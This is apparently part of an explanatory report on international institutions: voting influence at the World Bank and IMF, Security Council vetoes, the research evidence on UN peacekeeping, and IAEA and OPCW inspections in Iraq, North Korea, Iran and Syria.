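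The United States, with 16 per cent of the votes, cannot block new shares at the Bank alone, because approval needs 75 per cent. Members with roughly another 9 per cent must also have withheld their support. The Standard reports that American and other Western officials have resisted changes that would give China more votes, arguing that there is no consensus and that China lacks transparency. The review did produce smaller measures, including training for directors' staff and a working group for low-income countries, which have 2 per cent of the votes between them.

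### Influence outside the vote

Formal votes are rare on both boards, and the committee of ministers that advises the IMF takes none, according to the IMF's *Statements Given on the Occasion of the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2026). Payton argues that vote shares still matter because they shape the bargaining. The joint ministerial committee of the Bank and the IMF appears to have fallen short of consensus in April 2026, when its *Chair's Statement* by Svantesson (2026) reflected the views of "the majority of Committee Members".

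A small state that shares a director may not control its own votes. India's director at the World Bank also represents Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka and cannot split the group's votes, so Bangladesh's votes go the same way as India's even if Bangladesh disagrees.

Senior appointments are another source of influence. By convention an American heads the World Bank and a European heads the IMF, although neither treaty requires it and no single country has enough votes to appoint anyone. The convention lasts because the United States and the European governments support each other's candidates. During the latest review at the Bank, directors discussed requiring a double majority to appoint the president, as other development banks do, but the idea did not get the 85 per cent it needed. China has gained less from its growing weight. Its nationals hold five senior management posts at the World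 Bank and other development banks, as many as in 2021, and since 2020 it has lost the top jobs at several UN bodies.

Voluntary contributions give donors influence even where all states have equal votes. A donor that earmarks its contribution can decide what a programme does without persuading the plenary, and it can stop paying if it dislikes the result. More than 70 per cent of American contributions to UN bodies were voluntary, compared with 11 per cent of China's, according to a Center for Global Development study reported by The Standard. Some voluntary contributions have no conditions attached, so these figures measure each government's opportunity to use this influence rather than its actual use.

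In 2026 the World Bank dropped a target that 45 per cent of its lending should have climate benefits. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called for this in April, according to The Nation's *World Bank drops climate lending target amid US pressure*. France wanted to keep the target, and several shareholders signed a letter supporting the Bank's climate strategy. The directors for Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declined to sign, while India and Japan abstained. So the United States had some sympathy on the board, though it is hard to say how much that mattered. The United States did not get everything it wanted. Bessent had welcomed the coming expiry of the Bank's climate action plan (Fitzgerald 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*), but the Bank extended it.

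The political scientist Randall Stone offers a general account of such cases in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). He argues that an organisation follows its formal rules in ordinary business, which gives smaller members a real say. When the leading state has an important interest at stake, it goes around the rules, for instance by dealing directly with the organisation's management. The other members accept this because the leading state could otherwise act outside the organisation, and they would lose its money and cooperation. In return, it accepts fewer formal votes than it could have demanded. If Stone is right, the United States has more control than its vote share suggests when it has an important interest at stake, and may have less in ordinary business.

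His evidence comes largely from the IMF. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), he studied the policy conditions that the IMF attaches to loans. American influence narrowed these conditions only for countries that were important to the United States and in enough trouble to ask for its help. For other borrowers, IMF staff had broad authority to set the terms.

Malis, Rosendorff and Smith use a mathematical model in *A Political Economy of International Organizations* to ask why other contributors stay in an organisation that one state manipulates. In the model, each project has a development value, which ordinary members care about, and a political value, which only the leading state cares about. The staff want as many projects as possible. They can estimate a project's development value only imprecisely, but their estimates are more precise if they have more expertise. The leading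 state first announces how it will vote, then the staff decide whether to recommend the project, and finally the members vote.

If the staff know little, members are wary of their recommendations, so the staff need the leading state's votes and favour projects that it wants. Expert staff can find projects good enough to win over the other members, so extra votes are worth less to the leading state, which may prefer to leave if the staff become too expert. The other members also do best by giving the leading state a fairly large share of the votes, because the staff may otherwise be reluctant to put projects forward. The model deliberately uses extreme assumptions about motives, which Malis and colleagues do not claim are accurate. It shows that informal influence and voluntary membership can coexist, but it does not measure how much influence any real state has.

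### What an elected seat is worth

Measuring that influence is difficult because a government that receives more aid may simply be poorer or a closer ally. Elected seats on the Security Council help because a state holds one for two years and cannot stand for immediate re-election. If a state's aid jumps when it joins and drops when it leaves, long-standing poverty or alliance cannot easily explain the change.

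Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker used this approach in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). They followed aid to developing countries over several decades and compared each country's years on the Council with its other years. A country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent when it joined the Council, and its aid from the UN rose by 8 per cent. The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more, and its timing closely matched countries' election to the Council and departure from it. The rise in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the children's fund, which the United States has long had much control over.

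Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found similar patterns at the World Bank and the IMF in three papers. *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covers World Bank lending to 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. After allowing for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries, it finds that elected members of the UN Security Council received more projects but not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* (2009) finds that elected members were more likely to be in an IMF loan programme between 1951 and 2004. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examines up to 314 loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008 and finds that Council members' loans had about 30 per cent fewer conditions. More recent work cited by Malis and colleagues finds larger loans as well, so the evidence that members get favours is stronger than the evidence about what form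 the favours take.

Governments campaign for seats and may do so when their relations with the great powers are improving, so membership is not random. Extra money also doesn't prove that anyone changed a vote, though some cases are suggestive. Malis and colleagues, drawing on the 2015 paper, recount that in 1992 Zimbabwe, then an elected member, voted against an American-sponsored resolution on Iraq, was threatened with new IMF loan conditions, and reversed its position. They also note that Mark Copelovitch and Ryan Powers recently challenged the view that powerful states dominate these institutions.

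These favours look generous for a vote with a Banzhaf share of 1.65 per cent. The United States may offer them because it wants more than the nine votes a resolution needs. A resolution that passes by fourteen votes to one looks more legitimate than one that barely passes, and the index does not measure the value of the extra votes.

Money given for such reasons may also do less good. In *Geopolitics, Aid, and Growth* (2018), Dreher, Vera Eichenauer and Kai Gehring found that aid had a significantly smaller effect on economic growth if donors had committed it while the recipient was on the Council. The result also held for African countries alone, whose seats rotate more strictly, so that a country's turn depends less on its circumstances.

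Project evaluations suggest a milder effect. In *The Costs of Favoritism* (2013), Dreher, Stephan Klasen, Vreeland and Werker examined the ratings that World Bank projects received after completion. Projects approved while a country sat on the Council were on average no more likely to get a poor rating than others. They did worse only where the country already had high short-term debt. The two findings are compatible because a government that receives money for a sound road or clinic can spend what it saves on something else, which a project rating would not measure.

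## Have the Security Council and UN peacekeeping reduced war?

The Security Council responds to wars mainly by making decisions that bind governments, such as sanctions, and by sending peacekeeping missions. The missions have a much better record than the Council. Vetoes have kept the Council from acting on several of the worst wars since 1945, while most statistical studies find that peacekeepers reduce killing and help peace last.

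### How often permanent members use the veto

By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, which blocked 265 proposals, according to the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Vetoes outnumber blocked proposals because two or three members sometimes veto the same proposal.

| Member | All vetoes | Vetoes on new UN members | Vetoes since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
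| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes, many of them to keep states it expected to side with the West out of the UN. The United States did not cast its first veto until 1970, as Security Council Report's *The Veto* notes. Before then, it could usually find enough other members to defeat a draft resolution without a veto.

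Vetoes became rare after the Cold War but are now common again. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council – Veto List* shows 9 blocked drafts in the 1990s, 14 in the 2000s, 22 in the 2010s and 22 between January 2020 and September 2025. Twelve of those last 22 concerned the Middle East. Of the 26 US vetoes on the list since 1990, 22 were on the Middle East or the occupied Palestinian territories.

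The Council has still passed more than ten resolutions for every proposal it has blocked. In November 2025 it adopted resolution number 2,800, which renewed the peacekeeping mission in the Central African Republic (UN, 2025). But the ratio makes the Council look more effective than it is. Sponsors often drop a draft once a permanent member threatens to veto it, and the drafts that failed include demands that Russia stop its invasion of Ukraine and several calls for a ceasefire in Gaza.

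The Council can act forcefully when no permanent member blocks it. In 1990 it authorised the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In 1950 it backed the defence of South Korea, but only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many wars the Council's decisions have prevented. Some defenders of the veto argue that it has helped prevent war between the great powers, because the Council can never order action against one of them. That may be right, but it is almost impossible to test because nuclear weapons have discouraged those wars over the same period.

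### Ways around a veto

In November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution lets the Assembly meet in an emergency session and recommend action, including the use of force, if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace. Either a majority of UN members or any nine members of the Council (originally seven) can call the session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so the veto does not apply.

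The method had its greatest success in 1956, when Britain, France and Israel were attacking Egypt. Britain and France vetoed two draft Security Council resolutions on the crisis. The General Assembly then called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, and the three countries later withdrew. The Assembly was only partly responsible for this, because the United States had also refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to leave. The UN force helped mostly by making withdrawal less humiliating.

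In the same weeks the Assembly told the Soviet Union to withdraw from Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. In March 2022, after a Russian veto, 141 states voted to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not. A vote under Uniting for Peace can show how isolated a government is, but the Assembly depends on powerful states to pressure that government.

In April 2022 the Assembly also decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. The hope was that permanent members would veto less if they had to explain themselves to all member states. There is little sign of this so far. By the library's list, permanent members blocked 8 drafts in the 41 months before the rule and 17 in the 41 months after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for some of the increase, so the rule may still have discouraged a few vetoes.

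A recent case shows how little a General Assembly debate can change after a veto. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a draft to extend the mandate of a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, although eleven members supported it (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, but it has no power to renew the panel (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Britain says the sanctions are still in force, while Russia and China say they lapsed in 2025.

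### Does peace last longer with peacekeepers?

Peacekeepers are soldiers, police officers and civilians who serve under UN command, usually with the consent of the warring parties. They may monitor a ceasefire, patrol towns, disarm fighters or help run an election. Their effect is hard to measure because the UN may send missions to the most difficult wars, which could make peacekeeping look less effective than it is.

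In *Does Peacekeeping Keep the Peace?*, Fortna (2004) first studied where peacekeepers go. She then compared how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers after civil wars, allowing for factors that might affect both where they went and how long peace lasted, such as whether one side had won and how deadly the war had been. Peace lasted longer with peacekeepers. For her book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), she studied ceasefires in civil wars between 1989 and 1999 and interviewed people who had fought in three of the wars. In *Q&A* (Legatis, 2011), she estimates that peacekeeping cuts the risk of a country returning to war by about half.

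Fortna identifies four ways in which missions do this:

- They make a return to war more costly and peace more rewarding, for instance through aid.
- They reassure each side about the other's intentions.
- They keep accidents and the acts of rogue groups from escalating.
- They discourage either side, usually the government, from shutting the other out of politics.

Her method works only if she has allowed for the right factors, and if wars with and without missions are similar enough to compare. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti addressed the second condition by pairing conflicts that received a UN mission after the Cold War with similar conflicts that did not, and discarding those with no close match. They found that missions made peace last longer when they arrived after the fighting had ended, but that those arriving during a war had no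 detectable effect on how soon it ended.

Matching removes some guesswork, but it leaves fewer cases, and it can only match conflicts on things that somebody has measured.

### Do peacekeepers reduce killing during a war?

A peacekeeping mission may fail to end a war but still make it less deadly. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon tested this with monthly counts of UN personnel in African civil wars. Their first article, *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013), covered 1991 to 2008. Their model predicted about 106 deliberate killings of civilians a month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. More police were also associated with fewer killings, but more unarmed observers were not.

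The second article, *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014), examined deaths in battle from 1992 to 2011. A force of 10,000 troops was associated with a fall of about 70 per cent in these deaths. Police and observers made no clear difference, as one would expect if troops reduce deaths by physically separating armies.

These studies compare missions of different sizes, which reveals more than comparing wars with and without peacekeepers, but they can't rule out that governments send more troops when they expect a war to calm down. A few extreme months can also strongly influence such models, such as those in Rwanda in 1994, when the killing was enormous and the UN force was tiny. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis of the 2013 results, and the three researchers published a defence. The direction of their finding is more believable than its predicted size, a fall from 106 deaths to two.

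Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek's *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020) deals with selection better by using the strict rotation of African seats on the Security Council. The paper finds that African members get more peacekeepers sent to the places they care about, and that the extra peacekeepers protect civilians. Because the rotation is close to random, it is harder to argue that the peacekeepers simply went where violence was about to fall. The method assumes that a state's seat affects a nearby war only through peacekeeping, but a Council member may help in other ways too.

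### How much could a larger effort achieve?

Most studies of peacekeeping look at one effect at a time. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, tried to estimate the combined effect. A mission that reduces the fighting in a war this year makes the war easier to end later, and may also stop it from spreading to a neighbouring country. They used data from 1960 to 2013 to estimate how missions changed the chance that a conflict would start, escalate, continue or return, then simulated 2001 to 2013 under different peacekeeping policies.

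Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018) estimate in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This* that three or four more countries would have been in a major war in 2013 if there had been no peacekeeping after 2001. They also estimate that if the UN had instead spent $200 billion over the period on missions with strong mandates, there would have been up to two-thirds less major conflict than with no peacekeeping, and about 150,000 fewer battle deaths.

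That is roughly $1.3 million for each battle death avoided. Hegre and colleagues call this cost-effective because wars also kill many people through hunger and disease and do great economic damage, and the 150,000 figure excludes these harms. But their simulation can be no more reliable than the estimates it starts from, which are based on the same non-random deployments as those in other studies.

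Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) review this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They conclude that the question of whether peacekeeping works is largely settled, and that researchers should now ask which practices and mandates work, and where. Howard and Fortna wrote some of the research they review. Studies using different methods agree strongly, particularly on the risk of renewed war after a ceasefire. The evidence is weaker on whether missions can end a war in progress. Di Salvatore and Ruggeri add that researchers had not yet compared the short-term and long-term effects on a country's politics and economy.

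The usual statistics also leave out harm that peacekeepers themselves cause. In 2010 peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Peacekeepers in several missions have sexually abused people they were meant to protect.

### Rwanda, Srebrenica and the Congo

The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. After soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council voted to reduce the force to 270. The Council approved a larger force in May, but governments were slow to provide troops. The genocide killed around 800,000 people in about a hundred days.

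In Bosnia, the Council declared the town of Srebrenica a "safe area" in 1993. UN planners estimated that protecting Bosnia's six safe areas would take 34,000 extra troops, but the Council approved 7,600. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran a few hundred lightly armed Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica and killed about 8,000 men and boys.

No permanent member vetoed a rescue in either case. Dorn and Langille (2023) write in *The Evolution of the Use of Force in Peacekeeping* that the UN lacked both the political will and the means to use the force required. These disasters are consistent with the statistical averages, which link large forces of armed troops to lower death tolls. They also show that promising protection and then sending too few soldiers is dangerous, because civilians may stay in a place they would otherwise have left.

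Séverine Autesserre makes a different criticism in *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), which draws on hundreds of interviews. She argues that diplomats and UN staff misunderstood the violence in eastern Congo. They treated it as a result of national and regional politics, so they concentrated on agreements between leaders and a national election. Much of the fighting grew out of local disputes over land and power, and continued after the leaders had signed.

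Autesserre could be right about the Congo even if peacekeeping works on average. A mission can prevent a return to full-scale war while people in many villages remain unsafe, and a study that counts wars would count that mission as a success. Research in Liberia gives her view some support. Eric Mvukiyehe and Cyrus Samii compared communities with and without nearby UN deployments and found little sign that the deployments had made local people safer, although Liberia as a whole did not go back to war.

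### Why missions can work under a divided Council

The Council creates missions by resolution, so any permanent member can veto one. The permanent members disagreed bitterly over Ukraine in 2022, yet they all continued to support missions in several African countries. None of them had enough at stake there to prefer a war to a UN force.

The studies of peacekeeping mostly describe wars in which the great powers were willing to let the UN act, so they are a poor guide to what a mission could do elsewhere. The UN has never sent a peacekeeping force to stop the war in Ukraine, and in Syria it sent only a small group of unarmed observers, for four months in 2012. This is a particular problem for the ambitious scenario of Hegre and colleagues, because the six major wars of 2013 that they hope to reduce include those in Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where a permanent member or the government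 itself would probably have refused a UN force.

The permanent members also have to keep agreeing, because mandates expire. In Western Sahara, the UN had monitored a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, since 1991. On 30 October 2026 the United States proposed to end the mission the following April and to support autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed this (Boston 25 News, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*) and proposed a one-year extension instead. Only three members voted for the Russian draft, so it failed without the United States needing to veto it.

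The mandate ran out the next day, so the mission closed six months earlier than the United States had proposed and a year earlier than Russia had. It was already in difficulty because the ceasefire had collapsed in 2020 and the planned referendum on independence had never taken place. Oubachir and Lederer (2026), in *UN's Peacekeeping Mission in Western Sahara Enters Liquidation Phase After Mandate Expires*, quote an analyst who thinks the observers still helped to limit the fighting.

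### Fewer missions, troops and dollars

UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* listed eleven operations in October 2026. The mission in Western Sahara has since closed, and the force in Lebanon must finish at the end of December because the United States insisted on closing it, which will leave nine. The Council has not created a new UN-led peacekeeping operation since 2014, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute research cited in Asianet Newsable's *How Funding Cuts, Global Rivalries Are Weakening UN Peacekeeping Worldwide*. In 2024 China and Russia blocked a plan to put one in Haiti, and the Council later authorised a coalition of states to fight the gangs there.

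Peace operations run by the UN and other organisations had 78,633 people at the end of 2025, less than half the number in 2016. The National's *Global peacekeeper numbers at lowest point in 25 years* (2026), which reports these SIPRI figures, puts the steepest annual fall, 17 per cent, in 2025. In March 2026 the UN itself had 44,896 peacekeepers in the field, according to Adebajo's *The crisis in global peacekeeping* (2026).

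Unpaid dues caused much of the recent fall. The United States and China owe about half of the assessed contributions for peacekeeping. In July 2025 peacekeeping was $2 billion short on a budget of $5.6 billion. TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall* reported that the UN decided that autumn to send home about a quarter of its troops and police, or 13,000 to 14,000 people. The United States then owed over $2.8 billion. Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved a smaller budget of $5.1 billion in July 2026, but members may still not pay their shares.

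If Hultman, Kathman and Shannon are right that troop numbers matter, more people will die because of these cuts, but it is too early to measure how many. When a large contributor stops paying, it weakens every mission, including those it voted for, rather than only the one a veto would block.

The mission in the Central African Republic still has the Council's support. In 2025 the United States abstained on its renewal, but in November 2026 all fifteen members voted to extend it for another year, according to Africanews' *UN security council extends Central African Republic peacekeeping mission until 2027* (2026). The Council lowered the troop limit from 14,046 to 12,000, though only about 10,000 troops are there. allAfrica's *Centrafrique* reports that eleven of the fourteen armed groups that signed a peace agreement in 2019 have disbanded. It also describes an attack on the border town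 of Am Dafock in June 2026, in which 29 people died. About 17,500 residents fled to the area around a UN base, where the attackers wounded six peacekeepers.

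## Have inspection agencies kept states to limits on weapons?

Inspectors have a good record of confirming governments' declarations but have been less good at finding what governments hide. They also cannot force a government to comply after catching it in a violation.

Separate treaties cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and puts all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors.

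### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit, and a case can end in referral to the Security Council. The IAEA Statute, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, sets out the later steps.

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that holds it, and reports changes.
2. Inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant. They count items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind.
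3. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
4. The Board votes on whether the state has broken its obligations and, if so, calls on it to put things right.
5. The Board reports the breach to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The accounting in the second step uses a simple sum:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

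If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg. If it has 547 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The gap is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error is 80 kg, so inspectors there also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. For uranium, the quantity refers to uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share.

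| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unused compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* quotes the rule that inspectors should be able to detect a loss of nuclear material in about the time the state would need to make a weapon from it. Inspectors therefore visit a store of separated plutonium far more often than a store of natural uranium.

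The quantities are disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the lower figure is right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb even when the agency met its inspection goal. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, which member states would have to pay for.

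### Where states can stop the process

| Stage | What can stop it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state leaves something out | Iraq before 1991 |
| Inspection | The state rejects inspectors or refuses them entry | North Korea in 1993 |
| Board vote | The Board votes no, or waits | A 15-month wait over Iran |
| Security Council | A permanent member threatens or casts a veto | China over North Korea |
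| Any stage | The state leaves the NPT on three months' notice | North Korea in 2003 |

The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that safeguards cover. But a state can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of those assigned to it, according to Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024). The Statute also requires the Board to report non-compliance, but the Board decides what counts as non-compliance and when to report it. No state has a veto on the Board, so a suspected state's allies have to win a vote or persuade other members to wait.

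Some states face much lighter obligations. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only at particular plants, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose what to open to inspection.

### Iraq: the programme that inspectors missed

Iraq was an early member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in the country. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors had not visited. Iraq had also planned in 1990 to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel in its safeguarded reactors, but the war stopped it.

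The inspectors had mostly been checking whether declared material was still there, so a state could pass while running a second, undeclared programme. In response, the agency adopted a new aim of giving assurance that a state had no undeclared activities, as Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) described in work for the US Department of Energy.

Some changes needed no new treaty. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites. It also asked states to hand over a plant's design as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, the deadline was normally 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

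Other changes needed each state's consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that states can accept or refuse. A state that accepts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining and making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can take dust samples that reveal past enrichment.

According to the IAEA, 182 states had full safeguards agreements in 2024, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. For most of the other 62, it concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use, often because it was still evaluating the state. Some of the 45 states without the protocol have very little nuclear material.

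Inspection in Iraq worked well after 1991. The IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme during the 1990s, and when inspectors returned in late 2002 they found no sign that Iraq had revived it. The American government did not believe them and invaded in March 2003. Its own investigators later agreed with the inspectors.

### North Korea: caught, but not stopped

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. American satellite pictures also showed what looked like two hidden stores of nuclear waste.

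In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it froze its plutonium production under a deal with the United States, which promised in return fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

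The deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again, but the Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned from 2007 to 2009 under another deal and have not been back since. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, the agency still aims to be ready to return if North Korea asks.

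The Additional Protocol would not have solved this problem, because the inspectors had detected the false declaration within months using the tools they already had. The eight-year freeze on plutonium did more to limit the programme than the Board's vote, and North Korea agreed to the freeze because the United States offered something in return.

### Iran: from Board votes to lost access

Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002, when an exile group revealed it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and this time the Council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

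| Date | Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Criticised poor cooperation and asked for a full assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Asked for access and details of the uranium stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Shortly before the vote of November 2024, Iran offered to cap its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at about 185 kg, as Iran International reported. Iran also lobbied Brazil, South Africa and other Board members to vote no. The Board passed the resolution, Iran expanded enrichment, and by June 2025 the stock had grown to an estimated 440.9 kg. Opponents of the resolution can argue that it gave up a useful cap, but Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said at the time that the cap would not settle the wider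 questions about Iran's programme.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law.

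In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. The agreement stalled when Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. Iran had already declared the deal void when it formally ended it on the day of the Board's November vote.

The American and Israeli attacks of February 2026 interrupted inspections again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) states that inspectors had recently visited only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr power station. They did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was. Satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium.

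The agency is far from meeting its detection goals for the missing stock. The 440.9 kg of uranium, enriched to 60 per cent, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By the table above, inspectors should be able to detect the loss of one significant quantity within weeks, but they have not been able to check this stock for about seventeen months. Some of it may be under rubble, and Iran would have to enrich it further for an efficient weapon, but the agency can't say how much is left.

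After finding Iran non-compliant, the Board three times put off reporting it to the UN Security Council, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It reported Iran in September 2026, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Russia and China can also veto new sanctions, so an analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the move "an exercise in futility".

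The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to stop any permanent member of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back. The three European governments used this procedure in 2025, but it cannot make Russia and China enforce sanctions that they regard as lapsed.

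In November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September but had not visited any other facility. Iran's deputy foreign minister then ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

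### Chemical weapons: declared stocks and hidden ones

The OPCW has the clearest success of any inspection agency. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and its inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. The owners had largely lost interest in these weapons by the 1990s and might have destroyed at least some of them anyway, a doubt that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raise about treaty compliance in general. Inspection still let each owner see that the others were destroying theirs.

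Syria was a harder case. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb it. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country within a year. But chemical attacks continued, and inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. The government that took over after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 has let inspectors visit suspected sites. The OPCW thinks there may be more than a hundred of them.

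At first OPCW staff could say only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, not who. Investigators in a joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible, and they blamed Assad's government for several attacks. Russia ended the investigation in 2017 by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council.

At a special session in June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks. The decision needed two-thirds of those voting, and Russia had no veto. In 2020 a new OPCW team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017, and the following year the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Moving the decision to a body without a veto let investigators assign blame, but the members could not impose a punishment that mattered much to Assad.

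The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has used this power. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive board's members vote against it within twelve hours, so the inspected state's allies need a large majority to block it. At the IAEA, by contrast, the Board needs a majority to act against a state.

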